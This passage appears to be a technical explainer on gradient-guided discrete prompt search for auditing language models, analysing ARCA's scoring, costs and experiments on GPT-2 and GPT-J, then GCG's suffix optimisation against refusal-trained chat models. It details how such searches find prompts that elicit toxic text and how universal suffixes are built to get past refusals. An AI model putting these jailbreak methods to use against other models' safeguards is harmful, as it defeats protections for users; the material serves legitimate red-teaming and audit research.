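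### The two roles of an output token

Suppose the prompt is "The train leaves at", the current output is "noon today", and ARCA is updating the first output token while keeping "today" fixed. The first token affects $\log p(o \mid x)$ through both its own probability given the prompt and the probability of "today" given the prompt and that token.

The table compares two candidates, with invented probabilities.

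| Candidate | Probability after the prompt | Probability of "today" after the candidate | Log-probability of the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.05 | 0.10 | −3.00 − 2.30 = −5.30 |
| later | 0.0001 | 0.60 | −9.21 − 0.51 = −9.72 |

"Later today" is a common phrase, so "later" makes "today" much more likely than "noon" does. But "later" hardly ever follows "The train leaves at" in English, so the model would almost never produce it there. Overall, "noon today" is about 83 times as probable as "later today".

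The gradient at the token's embedding reflects only the token's effect on "today". To find the probability of the first output token, the program runs the network on the prompt and gets a log-probability for every vocabulary entry. It then looks up the entry for "noon". The embedding of "noon" was not an input to that run, so a small change to the embedding leaves the result exactly as it was. The embedding enters the network only afterwards, when the model predicts "today". A ranking based on this gradient would prefer "later" even if the first-order estimate had no error at all. (GPT-2 uses its embedding table a second time to calculate next-token scores, but this makes no difference here, because the gradient concerns only the vector in the input position.)

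The last output token is the extreme case because no output token comes after it, so its embedding has no effect on $\log p(o \mid x)$ and the gradient is zero. All 50,257 candidates get the same estimate from the log-probability, and only $\phi$ can distinguish them. In a search for English outputs, AutoPrompt would shortlist the tokens that look most English, whatever the prompt was. Exact scoring would still give most of them a very low probability, but it can only choose from the shortlist. If the output has just one token, every update to the output has this problem.

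### Splitting the score

The chain rule separates the two roles. With candidate $v$ in output position $i$,

$$\log p(o_{<i}, v, o_{>i} \mid x) = \log p(o_{<i} \mid x) + \log p(v \mid x, o_{<i}) + \log p(o_{>i} \mid x, o_{<i}, v).$$

The term $\log p(o_{<i} \mid x)$ is the same for every candidate $v$. The candidate is the token the model has to predict in $\log p(v \mid x, o_{<i})$ and part of the input in $\log p(o_{>i} \mid x, o_{<i}, v)$.

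Write $\phi(v)$ for the auditing objective with $v$ in position $i$. The score that ARCA wants to maximise is then

$$s(v) = \underbrace{\lambda \log p(o_{<i}, v \mid x)}_{\text{autoregressive term}} + \underbrace{\phi(v) + \lambda \log p(o_{>i} \mid x, o_{<i}, v)}_{r(v)}.$$

ARCA computes the autoregressive term exactly and uses a first-order estimate only for the remainder, $r(v)$. In the train example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi$ left out, the autoregressive term is −3.00 for "noon" and −9.21 for "later", and the remainders are −2.30 and −0.51 respectively. AutoPrompt's gradient carries information only about the remainders.

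The autoregressive term needs no approximation because a log-probability is linear in the label. Let $\ell$ be the list of log-probabilities that the network returns after reading $x$ and $o_{<i}$, with one number per vocabulary entry. Let $y$ be the one-hot vector of the token in position $i$. Then

$$\log p(o_i \mid x, o_{<i}) = y \cdot \ell.$$

The network computes $\ell$ before it receives the token in position $i$, so $\ell$ does not depend on $y$. This part is therefore linear, and a first-order estimate of it is exact however far apart the two tokens are. One forward pass gives its value for all 50,257 candidates. The remaining part is nonlinear because the token's embedding passes through every layer of the network, so a first-order estimate of it is only approximate.

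This also limits the earlier point that one-hot gradients and embedding gradients rank candidates in the same way. They do so for a token that is only an input. The one-hot vector of an output token has two uses, since it picks a row from the embedding table and also serves as the label for the model's prediction. If a program differentiates the score with respect to $y$ in both places, the entry for token $v$ is

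$$\lambda \ell_v + e_v \cdot \nabla r,$$

which is ARCA's estimate before any averaging. The missing term is therefore a result of differentiating at the embedding, and a programmer who differentiated with respect to a shared one-hot vector would have included it automatically.

In the 2023 experiments where the output was open, much of the remainder was exact too, because the program could look up $\phi(v)$ in its table of per-token scores. Only the log-probability of later output tokens had to be estimated. The last output token has no later tokens, so ARCA ranked its candidates exactly and the shortlist was certain to contain the best token. AutoPrompt has no gradient information about the model at this position.

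The preprint's text defines the autoregressive term as $\lambda$ times a log-probability, but its pseudocode adds the plain probability, with neither the logarithm nor $\lambda$. The derivation supports the version with the logarithm. A program that follows the pseudocode can rank tokens differently, because the logarithm affects the order of the totals once another term is added. In the train example, with exact remainders, the plain probabilities give 0.05 − 2.30 = −2.25 for "noon" and 0.0001 − 0.51 = −0.51 for "later". This ranks "later" first, which is the error that the autoregressive term was meant to correct.

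### Averaging gradients from random tokens

The remainder still needs a first-order estimate. HotFlip and the universal-trigger method take the gradient at the current token, but most candidates are far from that token, so the estimate is poor for them. ARCA instead takes the gradient at $k$ tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and averages the results.

Each gradient gives a first-order estimate for every candidate $v$. Averaging these estimates over the random tokens $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ gives

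$$r(v) \approx e_v \cdot \bar{g} + C, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla r(v_j).$$

The number $C$ contains every term that does not depend on the candidate $v$, so it does not affect the ranking. (The main text of the preprint mistakenly says that $C$ "does include" $v$, but the appendix corrects this.) The program can still rank the whole vocabulary by multiplying the embedding table by one vector.

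Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging could help in two ways. It may reduce the variance of the first-order estimate, and it may approximate the score better across the whole vocabulary, since a first-order estimate gets worse with distance from the token where the program took the gradient.

The earlier example of a curved score, $g(t) = t - t^2$, illustrates both. Suppose five tokens have the one-number embeddings 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. Their true scores are 0, 0.25, 0, −2 and −6, so the token at 0.5 is the best. The slope at $t$ is $1 - 2t$, which is 1 at the current token, 0. This positive slope ranks tokens with larger embeddings higher, so a shortlist of two contains the tokens at 3 and 2, the two worst in the vocabulary. The average slope over all five tokens, however, is −1.6, which ranks tokens with smaller embeddings higher. The shortlist then contains the tokens at 0 and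 0.5, and exact scoring picks the token at 0.5.

A small sample can still produce a poor shortlist. If the program drew only the tokens at 0 and 0.5, the average slope would be 0.5 and the shortlist would again contain the tokens at 3 and 2. Drawing more tokens makes this less likely. For independent draws, the standard deviation of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so averaging 32 gradients makes it about 5.7 times smaller than for a single gradient.

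The average of several linear estimates is itself linear, so in this example it always ranks one of the two end tokens first and can't put 0.5 at the top. Averaging can improve the ranking, but it can't represent the curve, so ARCA still needs exact scores for the shortlist.

The second conjecture would hold exactly if token embeddings followed a normal distribution. By Stein's lemma, the average gradient over that distribution would then equal the slope of the least-squares linear fit to the score across the whole distribution. Real vocabularies are finite sets of points and don't follow a normal distribution, so this result makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

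A gradient taken at the current token should be more accurate for nearby candidates than an average over the vocabulary. GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that models mishandle, relies on this and considers only nearby tokens. ARCA is somewhat less accurate near the current token but gives a rough guide to all the others. This tradeoff is reasonable when the search starts from random text, because a good token could be anywhere.

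The evidence for averaging comes from reversal, where the output is fixed. There are no output tokens to update and the autoregressive term plays no part, so ARCA and AutoPrompt differ only in how they compute the gradient. ARCA found more prompts. This supports averaging as a whole but doesn't separate the two conjectured reasons for it, because ARCA used 32 gradients from random tokens and AutoPrompt used one from the current token. Testing a single gradient from one random token would have shown how much of the benefit came from the number of gradients and how much from the choice of token.

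### Prompt tokens and the perplexity term

For prompt tokens, the pseudocode sets the autoregressive term to zero. This is correct for $\log p(o \mid x)$, which is conditional on the prompt, so computing it doesn't involve predicting any prompt tokens. Each prompt token is therefore only an input, and the gradient at its embedding reflects its whole effect.

The gradient alone is no longer enough for prompt tokens once the auditor adds the perplexity term to make prompts more readable. The model then has to predict every prompt token after the first and also use it as input for later predictions, just as it does with output tokens. The gradient at the embedding of $x_i$ shows how the token affects the probability of later prompt tokens, but not how well it follows from the words before it. For the last prompt token, the perplexity term has no gradient.

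An exact correction is available. If the perplexity term has weight $\lambda_{\text{perp}}$, the missing part of the estimate for a candidate $v$ in prompt position $i$ (after the first) is

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{perp}}}{m-1} \log p(v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

and one forward pass gives it for the whole vocabulary. Jones and colleagues do not say whether their experiments included it. If a program follows the pseudocode literally, it leaves this part out of the shortlist and counts it only in the exact scores of step 4.

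The omission could matter. In a four-token prompt with $\lambda_{\text{perp}} = 1$, a candidate that has probability 0.1 after the preceding words and one that has probability 0.000001 differ by 11.5 in log-probability, which contributes a third of that, or 3.8 points, to the objective. A shortlist that ignores this difference will contain few tokens that fit the sentence, and exact scoring can then only pick the least awkward of them. Some of the gibberish in ARCA's prompts may therefore come from how it builds the shortlist, and a higher weight on readability would only partly remove it.

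### The cost of one update

Three settings determine how much computation ARCA needs: the number of gradients to average, the number of candidates to score exactly, and the maximum number of iterations. Jones and colleagues used 32 gradients, 32 candidates and 50 iterations in all their experiments. They chose 32 because that was the most they could reliably fit in a single graphics card's memory, so it may not be the best value.

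The table counts the runs of the network that one update to an output token requires.

| Operation | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive term for the whole vocabulary | 1 | 0 |
| Gradients at 32 random tokens | 32 | 32 |
| Exact scores for 32 candidates | 32 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 32 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 129 forward passes. Scoring every candidate exactly would take 50,257 forward passes, about 390 times as many. Multiplying the embedding table by $\bar{g}$ adds little, because it is the same size as one step of every forward pass, in which GPT-2 turns its final internal vector into scores for the vocabulary.

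Jones and colleagues say the ranking needs one forward pass, one backward pass and one matrix multiplication. They count a batch of 32 texts as a single pass, which is reasonable because a graphics card processes the batch in parallel. The table gives the number of texts instead, because memory use and total computation depend on it.

The stopping test in step 5 does not require another pass, because the run that scored the chosen candidate already shows whether every output token is the most probable one in its position.

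In the pseudocode, one iteration updates every prompt and output token once. With three prompt tokens and two output tokens, 50 iterations make 250 updates. An update to a prompt token doesn't need the autoregressive term, so it takes the equivalent of 128 forward passes. A search that fails after all 50 iterations therefore takes the equivalent of about 32,100 forward passes, fewer than one exact update of one position. Exact coordinate ascent with the same number of updates would need about 12.6 million.

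In the reversal experiments on toxic comments, ARCA took an average of 11.5 seconds to return a correct prompt for a three-token output. The preprint lists both 1.9 and 9.22 seconds as averages for outputs "of length 2", but the experiment covered outputs of one, two and three tokens, so the 1.9 seconds is almost certainly for one-token outputs. GBDA took 20.4 seconds regardless of output length, and neither ARCA nor AutoPrompt ever needed more than a minute.

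ARCA was also much faster than AutoPrompt, even though each update requires 32 gradients in ARCA and only one in AutoPrompt. This is probably because ARCA's better shortlists let it finish in fewer updates.

### Where the search can fail

A shortlist of 32 tokens covers about 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary. If the estimate leaves out the needed token, ARCA cannot select it until the next cycle, when new random tokens produce a different average gradient.

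Gradient shortlists may add less than their central role in these algorithms suggests. *An Open Framework for Unifying and Advancing Discrete Text Optimization* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four open chat models, with a fixed target and the same limit on computation for each, and ranked them by how far they reduced the error on the target text. PAL, a variant of GCG, had an average rank of about 3. RAL, which is PAL with a random array of numbers in place of the gradient, averaged about 5. The difference is larger than the 1.48 ranks needed for statistical significance, so the gradient helps, but RAL still ranked level with GCG, the best-known gradient attack, by picking candidates at random and then scoring them exactly.

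That comparison concerns prompt tokens. Random shortlists would probably do much worse for output tokens, because only a few tokens are likely to come next at a given point in the output, while many different prompt tokens can make a given reply more likely. If ten tokens are plausible at that point, 32 random draws from the vocabulary will include one of them less than 1% of the time. ARCA's autoregressive term, which is exact, finds all ten with one forward pass, so it probably helps joint search more than the gradient does.

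Even with perfect shortlists, ARCA can get stuck when only changing two tokens at once would raise the score, as it did in the small example at $\lambda = 1$. Restarting from a different point can help. Jones and colleagues ran every optimiser five times with different random seeds in their reversal tests.

ARCA can miss a solution even when one certainly exists. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the exact prompts given to a language model with 33 million parameters. The prompts were random sequences of one to ten tokens, and the search could use the model's scores for every possible next token. ARCA recovered 10.1% of the prompts, while the researchers' own algorithm, SODA, recovered 79.5% with a similar limit on computing time. SODA optimises a smooth mixture of tokens, as GBDA does, and regularly resets part of its state to escape from poor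 solutions. Without the resets, it recovered 44.2%.

This task is stricter than an audit, because an auditor accepts any prompt that produces the behaviour, while Skapars and colleagues accepted only the original prompt. The output was also fixed, so ARCA's autoregressive term had no role. But the original prompt always existed and had the length the search assumed, so ARCA's misses were failures of the search. Skapars and colleagues conclude that gradients taken at mixtures of tokens guide a search better than those taken only at real tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because GBDA also uses mixtures and did worse than ARCA in the 2023 reversal tests.

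The auditor sets the prompt and output lengths before the search starts, and ARCA can't change them. An auditor who doesn't know the right lengths has to try several. Covering prompts of two to eight tokens with outputs of one to three takes 21 searches, each with its own restarts. Jones and colleagues list adaptive lengths among the improvements they left for later work.

ARCA also needs gradients, and therefore white-box access. Jones and colleagues say that auditing a model through an interface that returns only its replies is an open problem. The result for RAL suggests that an auditor could choose prompt tokens without gradients, since random candidates with exact scores did fairly well in that comparison. However, exact scores require the probability of a chosen output, and the autoregressive term requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Skapars and colleagues note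 that many chatbot services reveal some next-token scores. An incomplete list would still limit which output tokens ARCA could consider.

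## What joint search found in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on the larger GPT-J, and presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. Both models were trained only to predict text, with no alignment training to teach them to refuse requests. The results are now mainly of historical interest, and are more useful for understanding the search method than for judging the safety of current chatbots.

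Two of the experiments were reversals and the others were joint searches. Almost all the exact success rates in the paper come from the reversals, so they don't measure joint search.

### Reversing toxic comments

The first set of target outputs came from CivilComments, a collection of online comments that human annotators rated for toxicity. From 1.8 million comments, Jones and colleagues kept the ones that at least half the annotators considered toxic and that GPT-2's tokeniser splits into one, two or three tokens. This left 68 comments of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. For each comment, ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA searched for prompts of two to eight tokens, with five runs from different random seeds.

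ARCA nearly always had the highest success rate on both models, and its relative lead was greatest on the longer comments. It still failed more than half the time on three-token comments. GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time on three-token comments with GPT-2 and found hardly any prompts for GPT-J.

Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, because a comment may not be the greedy completion of any prompt of the right length. Jones and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalised success rate, which counts only comments for which at least one run of any optimiser found a prompt. On three-token comments with GPT-2, averaged over prompt lengths, the normalised rates were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

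Normalisation removes the impossible comments, but it also removes any that have a suitable prompt if all three methods missed it. Suppose 60 out of 100 comments have a suitable prompt, the three methods together solve 20 of them, and ARCA succeeds in 58% of its runs on those 20. Its normalised rate is 58%, but it succeeds in only about 19% of its runs on the 60 solvable comments. This inflates every method's rate, and adding a stronger method would lower the others' rates by bringing harder comments into the count. With a single method and a single prompt length, five runs per comment would guarantee a normalised rate of at least 20%, since every comment counted would have at least one success.

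At a given prompt length, normalisation divides all three raw rates by the same number, so it raises the rates without changing ARCA's lead of about two to one over AutoPrompt. GBDA's rate rose from less than 1% to 4%, at least a fourfold increase. If ARCA's rate rose by the same factor, its raw rate on three-token comments was roughly 15% or less. This estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded and averaged over seven prompt lengths.

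GBDA may have done poorly partly because of how the researchers ran it. Each GBDA run consisted of eight parallel searches, so it used an amount of computation comparable to the other methods. But at the end, the researchers took the most probable token in each position, whereas GBDA's inventors kept drawing texts from the probability table until one worked. *TROPT* (2026), the framework Ben-Tov and Sharif built to compare 14 search methods, draws 100 texts at the end of a GBDA search and keeps the best.

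With the perplexity term and a fixed opening phrase, some of ARCA's prompts became readable enough to be informative. Several mentioned an ethnic or national group and led GPT-2 to complete them with an insult about that group. Others seemed innocuous but produced swearing.

A later approach to the same task trains a model on text in reverse order to generate words likely to come before a given toxic statement. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* reports that such a model, with 160 million parameters, outperformed GCG on the probability of toxic continuations, a looser measure than an exact greedy match.

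### Prompts that end in a senator's name

The second reversal experiment used the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. Jones and colleagues ran it once with any tokens allowed in the prompt and once with lowercase tokens only, because many of the nonsensical results were lists of capitalised words. The table gives unnormalised success rates, averaged across prompt lengths.

| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
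|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA's success rate never exceeded 5%. The lowercase rule makes the task harder because it excludes natural lead-ins such as "Florida Senator", and it hurt AutoPrompt more than ARCA. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded about 1.2 times as often as AutoPrompt when any tokens were allowed and 1.8 times as often when only lowercase tokens were. ARCA also did better on the toxic comments, and its relative lead grew as the targets got longer.

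Some of the prompts exposed factual errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas. Jones and colleagues also list temporal errors, which are statements that were once true, such as naming Rick Scott in response to a prompt about Florida's governor. Other completions attached a senator's name to an insulting description.

In these examples, the search started from a name and looked for any prompt that would produce it, so a success shows only that such a prompt exists, not that the model usually makes the mistake. The labels are also debatable, since the list of temporal errors includes "Obama challenger" completed with Mitt Romney, which fairly describes the 2012 election.

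### Searches with an open output

The main joint experiment looked for non-toxic prompts that produce toxic outputs. Prompts had two to six tokens, and the output's length was within one token of the prompt's. To succeed, a pair had to satisfy $f(x) = o$ and the toxicity limits described earlier (under 0.01 for every prompt token, over 0.5 for at least one output token).

ARCA found such pairs on both models at every combination of lengths. AutoPrompt never found a pair that met the toxicity condition. Jones and colleagues describe ARCA as reliable on this task, but they only plot its success rates and give no overall percentage. The number of searches behind each point is also unclear, since the text gives five runs of each optimiser and the caption gives 200 random restarts.

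One set of curves shows how often a pair of prompt and output met all the conditions, and the other shows how often the prompt produced the output, whether or not the pair passed the toxicity test. A search can succeed on the second measure and fail on the first because the auditing objective and the success test use different criteria.

The objective adds the logarithms of the toxicity probabilities of all the output tokens, so it is highest when every token is likely to be toxic, although the test requires only one toxic token. An output with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 passes the test but contributes −7.0 to the objective, so the search ranks it below an output with two probabilities of 0.4, which contributes −1.8 but fails the test. The objective is less strict than the test for prompts, because a prompt token with a toxicity probability of 0.05 lowers the score by only 0.05 but disqualifies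 the pair.

Jones and colleagues also ran joint searches with prompts that began with the name of a well-known person followed by "is a" or "has a". These produced many insults, sexual remarks and false accusations of crimes. Many of the prompts contained words that were individually acceptable but already suggested a sexual or criminal subject. The per-token limit therefore keeps openly toxic words out of the prompt but doesn't guarantee that the prompt is innocent.

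The other joint task was to find French or German prompts with English outputs. The published success rates cover only GPT-2. The prompt and the output had the same length, and the researchers excluded punctuation tokens because their language scores were unreliable. ARCA found some pairs at every length, and AutoPrompt found none. ARCA failed more often here than on the toxicity task, and Jones and colleagues conjecture that this is because language switches are harder to find.

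### Which part of ARCA made the difference

ARCA and AutoPrompt had the same limits on candidates and iterations, so only averaging gradients can explain ARCA's lead in reversal. Averaging helped substantially, but AutoPrompt still solved many of the same problems.

In joint search, ARCA uses both averaging and the autoregressive term, while AutoPrompt uses neither. Jones and colleagues credit the autoregressive term for ARCA's success, but they didn't separate its effect from that of averaging by testing each one alone.

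| | Gradient at the current token | Average of gradients at random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the autoregressive term | AutoPrompt: no successful pairs | Not tested |
| With the autoregressive term | Not tested | ARCA: successful pairs at every length |

Their explanation is still the most likely one. For averaging to be responsible, it would have to make a method that never succeeds succeed reliably, but in reversal it improved AutoPrompt's results by a factor of about two at most in the reported averages. The results for one-token outputs also support their explanation. ARCA ranks the candidates for a single output token exactly, so averaging can help only with the prompt tokens. Reversal tests how well a method chooses prompt tokens for a given output, and ARCA's relative lead there was smaller on short outputs than on long ones. Yet AutoPrompt found no successful pairs in the joint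 task, even with one-token outputs.

ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt could also depend on how the researchers implemented AutoPrompt. ARCA's shortlists used exact toxicity and language scores from a table, whereas the paper describes AutoPrompt as making a single first-order estimate of the whole relaxed objective. If the program differentiated with respect to a one-hot vector, that estimate would include the table's values exactly. If it differentiated with respect to the embedding, the table would contribute no gradient, and AutoPrompt would have chosen output tokens without any information about their toxicity. Part of ARCA's advantage would then have come from the table. Giving AutoPrompt the same table and adding only the autoregressive term would show whether it did.

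The published joint results include neither GBDA nor prompt-only search. GBDA would have been a useful comparison because, in the version Jones and colleagues define, its probability table covers the output positions as well as the prompt. Its gradient should therefore reflect how likely each output token is after the preceding text, information that AutoPrompt lacks.

Later researchers have run ARCA with very different settings. Skapars and colleagues averaged only 10 gradients but computed exact scores for 700 candidates per update, for up to 700 updates, or about 490,700 forward passes. *TROPT* keeps the average over 32 gradients but gives ARCA and AutoPrompt the same 512 candidates, drawn from the 256 best-ranked tokens per position. This isolates the effect of averaging more cleanly, but can't test the autoregressive term because the target is fixed. Both studies used far more candidates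 than the 32 in the 2023 experiments, so the original success rates may understate how well ARCA performs with a larger search.

### What counted as a change of language

GPT-2 continued other French prompts as English text, as it did when it completed "est" as "estuary". It completed "par" with "allelism", "trop" with "ical cycl" and "dont" with "know what", treating the first two as the beginnings of "parallelism" and "tropical" and the third as "don't" without its apostrophe.

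The German results have the same problem. One returned prompt is "sow", which GPT-2 completed with "the seeds". Several others contain "albeit", another English word that the language identifier evidently associated with German when given the token alone.

Longer prompts can have the same problem. Many lead to "of the" or "in the", phrases so common in English that a model may produce them whenever the preceding text makes no sense. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts are ungrammatical or lack spaces, but argue that they still reveal abrupt changes during generation. Their argument is reasonable for some pairs but clearly wrong for "sow". They don't report what share of the pairs a French or German speaker would accept as a real change of language.

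In such cases, it is often impossible to tell from two or three tokens whether the model has switched languages or just finished a word. A longer output would help, but the search would then have to get more tokens right at once.

### From GPT-2 to larger models

Jones and colleagues also asked whether the prompts became more natural as the audited model improved. They took prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-J complete with two-token toxic comments, sampled 100 for each prompt length, and measured their log-perplexity with GPT-3 davinci-002, a larger OpenAI model. Log-perplexity is the perplexity term with its sign reversed, so lower values mean more predictable text. The searches had no term favouring readable prompts.

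GPT-J's prompts scored lower at every length, by 0.6 to 5.0 points, with an average of 1.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, a difference of 1.8 means a typical token is about six times as probable. Jones and colleagues conclude that their method finds more natural prompts as models get larger. The evidence comes from only two models, which also differ in their training data, and many of the GPT-J prompts are still not grammatical English.

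The last experiment tested transfer, which is whether a prompt found on one model also works on another. Transfer matters to auditors who can't get the gradients of the model they are auditing. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completes with two-token toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3 davinci-002. GPT-3 produced the same first token for 50 of the prompts and the same full comment for 4. The researchers read the outputs and judged 21 of the 100 to be toxic.

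With only 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the toxic share runs from about 14% to 30%. The lack of a comparison group is a larger problem. These prompts came from reversal, which doesn't require the prompt to be harmless, and most of the ten randomly chosen GPT-2 prompts printed in the paper contain swear words, slurs or insults. GPT-3 may have produced toxic text simply because it was continuing toxic text. Testing other three-token prompts with similar language would have shown how often that happens without optimisation.

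The evidence that pairs found by joint search transfer between models is limited to a few examples. Two prompts about American politicians drew insults from both GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the wording differed. An exact-match test would count these as failures, even though the insulting behaviour transferred.

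## How Greedy Coordinate Gradient differs from ARCA

The 2023 tests of ARCA used models that had not been trained to refuse requests. Zou and colleagues designed GCG for chat models with this training. Both methods change one token at a time and use exact scores to make the final choice. Unlike ARCA, GCG keeps the output fixed and considers every editable position before each change.

### A fixed opening instead of a free output

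Suppose a developer has told a chat model to answer only in English, and an auditor wants to know whether extra text can make it answer in French. The user's request is "Give me a recipe for soup". GCG leaves the request and the chat template alone and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens after the request. It then searches for suffix tokens that make one chosen opening likely, such as "Bien sûr, voici une recette de soupe" ("Of course, here is a recipe for soup"). If $x$ is the whole input and $t$ is the opening, the loss is

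$$L(x) = -\log p(t \mid x),$$

and the program minimises it over the suffix tokens only. In the attacks on refusals that Zou and colleagues studied, the opening agreed to the request and repeated it.

Zou and colleagues had two reasons for not fixing the full reply. Fixing it allows only one answer when many would do, and the model may assign some of the others a higher probability. A full reply also suits only one request, and they wanted a universal suffix, one that works on many requests. The first reason is also the main argument for joint optimisation. Jones and colleagues let the search choose the output, while Zou and colleagues fixed only a phrase with which most acceptable answers could begin.

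The target phrase can also be too short. Earlier attacks on models that accept images as well as text often needed only the first token of the reply as a target. Zou and colleagues warn that, with text alone, such a target can produce a suffix that overrides the request. For example, "Forget the soup and sing me something in French" would make "Bien" a likely first token, but the user would get no recipe. If the target mentions the recipe, overriding the request becomes much less useful.

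The loss depends only on the opening of the reply. Zou and colleagues rely on the intuition that a model whose most likely reply starts by complying will probably continue to comply. This is plausible for a model trained to predict text, since a French sentence that announces a recipe usually precedes a French recipe. But the objective doesn't enforce this, and the model could write the opening and then return to English. A low loss is therefore only a sign that an attack may work, and someone still has to read the reply to check whether it did.

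### One step of GCG

A perfectly greedy search would test every possible swap at every suffix position and make the best one. *Faster-GCG* (2024) writes this as a search for the best pair of position and token. Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, the models in the main 2023 tests, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 swaps, each of which would need a forward pass. GCG approximates this search.

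1. Run the model on the current input followed by the opening, and compute the loss. One backward pass then gives the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which are the ones with the largest estimated fall in the loss.
3. Make $B$ copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
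4. Compute the exact loss of every copy with a forward pass.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and return to step 1.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix, shortlists of 256 tokens, batches of 512 swaps and 500 steps. Together the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps, and each batch tests about a tenth of them. Step 3 ignores a token's rank within its shortlist, so the 256th token is as likely to enter the batch as the first. The program uses the gradient only to narrow 640,000 possible swaps to 5,120. It then picks the swap with the lowest exact loss from those it has drawn at random.

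*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) explains that each new suffix must be scored exactly because a gradient describes gradual changes, and swapping a token is not gradual. As with ARCA, though, the published pseudocode doesn't compare the best new suffix with the current one. If every new suffix in a batch is worse than the current one, the program still keeps the best of them, and the loss rises.

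### One suffix for many requests and models

For a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses. Write $w$ for the suffix, $x_j$ for the $j$-th request and $t_j$ for the opening that goes with it. The total over requests and models is

$$L(w) = \sum_{M} \sum_{j} -\log p_M(t_j \mid x_j, w),$$

where $p_M$ is the probability under model $M$. The program uses the sum of the gradients to build the shortlists, and the sum of the exact losses to choose the swap.

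For a single model, it makes no difference whether a program takes gradients with respect to embeddings or one-hot vectors, but one-hot vectors are more convenient when there are several models. Two models may have embeddings of different sizes, in which case their embedding gradients can't be added. But if the models share a tokeniser, their one-hot gradients have one entry for each token in the same vocabulary, so the program can add them directly. Zou and colleagues used this to search on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna together.

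Greedy Coordinate Gradient scales each request's gradient to unit length before adding the gradients together. With one request, this would not change the ranking of tokens at any position, but with several it can. Suppose the estimated gains from tokens A and B are 6 and 8 for one request, and 0.8 and −0.6 for another. Without scaling, the totals are 6.8 for A and 7.4 for B, so B ranks higher because the first request has the longer gradient. Scaling changes the first request's gains to 0.6 and 0.8 and leaves the second's unchanged, so A ranks higher, with a total of 1.4 against 0.2. The exact losses are not scaled in the pseudocode, so a request with large changes in loss can still dominate the final choice, even though all the requests had equal weight in the shortlist.

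The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than starting with all of them. It also saves computation early on, when the sum includes fewer requests. With all 25 requests and two models, each candidate suffix has 50 losses, so a batch of 512 candidates takes 25,600 forward passes.

A universal suffix would be harder to find by joint optimisation than with fixed output openings, which leave only the suffix to search for. The requests could share a suffix, but under joint optimisation each would also need its own output tokens, so 25 requests with five-token outputs would add 125 tokens to the search.

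### ARCA with the output held fixed

The table compares the two methods, with compute figures from the 2023 settings. The unit of compute is one forward pass, and a backward pass counts as two.

| | ARCA | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Tokens of the prompt and the output | Suffix tokens only |
| Choice of position | Each position in turn, from left to right | Whichever position has the best swap in the batch |
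| Where it takes gradients | At 32 random tokens in one position, then averages them | At the current tokens, for all positions at once |
| What is exact | The probability of a candidate output token after the preceding text, and the scores of all shortlisted tokens | The losses of the sampled swaps |
| What counts as success | The greedy completion equals the output, and $\phi$ exceeds a threshold | An exact match with a target string, or a reply that makes a reasonable attempt at the request |
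| Cost of one change | About 128 for a prompt token, 129 for an output token | About 515 |

Fixing ARCA's output removes the first difference in the table, because both methods then change only input tokens. It also gives them the same goal. Let the output be the string $t$ and let $\phi$ be the reversal objective, which is 1 when the output is $t$. ARCA's relaxed objective becomes

$$1 + \lambda \log p(t \mid x) = 1 - \lambda L(x).$$

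Since $\lambda$ is positive, this is highest where GCG's loss is lowest. The value of $\lambda$ no longer affects which prompts are best, and the two methods search for the same prompts.

ARCA's estimate also simplifies to $e_v \cdot \bar{g}$, because the autoregressive term applies only to candidates for output tokens and is therefore zero for every prompt candidate $v$. This is AutoPrompt's estimate with an average gradient instead of a single one.

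Unlike ARCA, GCG keeps AutoPrompt's single gradient at the current tokens but searches all positions at once. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) traces the development from HotFlip's single best guess, through AutoPrompt's shortlist, to GCG's search over the whole suffix. ARCA branches off after AutoPrompt. Skapars and colleagues describe it as similar to GCG, except that it takes one position at a time and averages its gradients. Their description is accurate for their task, where the output was fixed, but it omits the autoregressive term, without which ARCA could hardly search for outputs.

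One of the two tasks in the GCG paper is reversal on a chat model. Zou and colleagues chose target strings of 3 to 44 tokens and let the search fill the entire user message. ARCA could have run on this task without changing its objective, but they compared GCG only with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, another method that optimises embeddings. Neither of the original papers therefore compares ARCA and GCG directly.

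### When the position comes first

A search that chooses the position before evaluating the candidates can miss a better swap. In a small example, a suffix has three positions and a current loss of 4.0, and the gradient gives a shortlist of three tokens for each position. The table gives the exact loss after each of the nine possible swaps.

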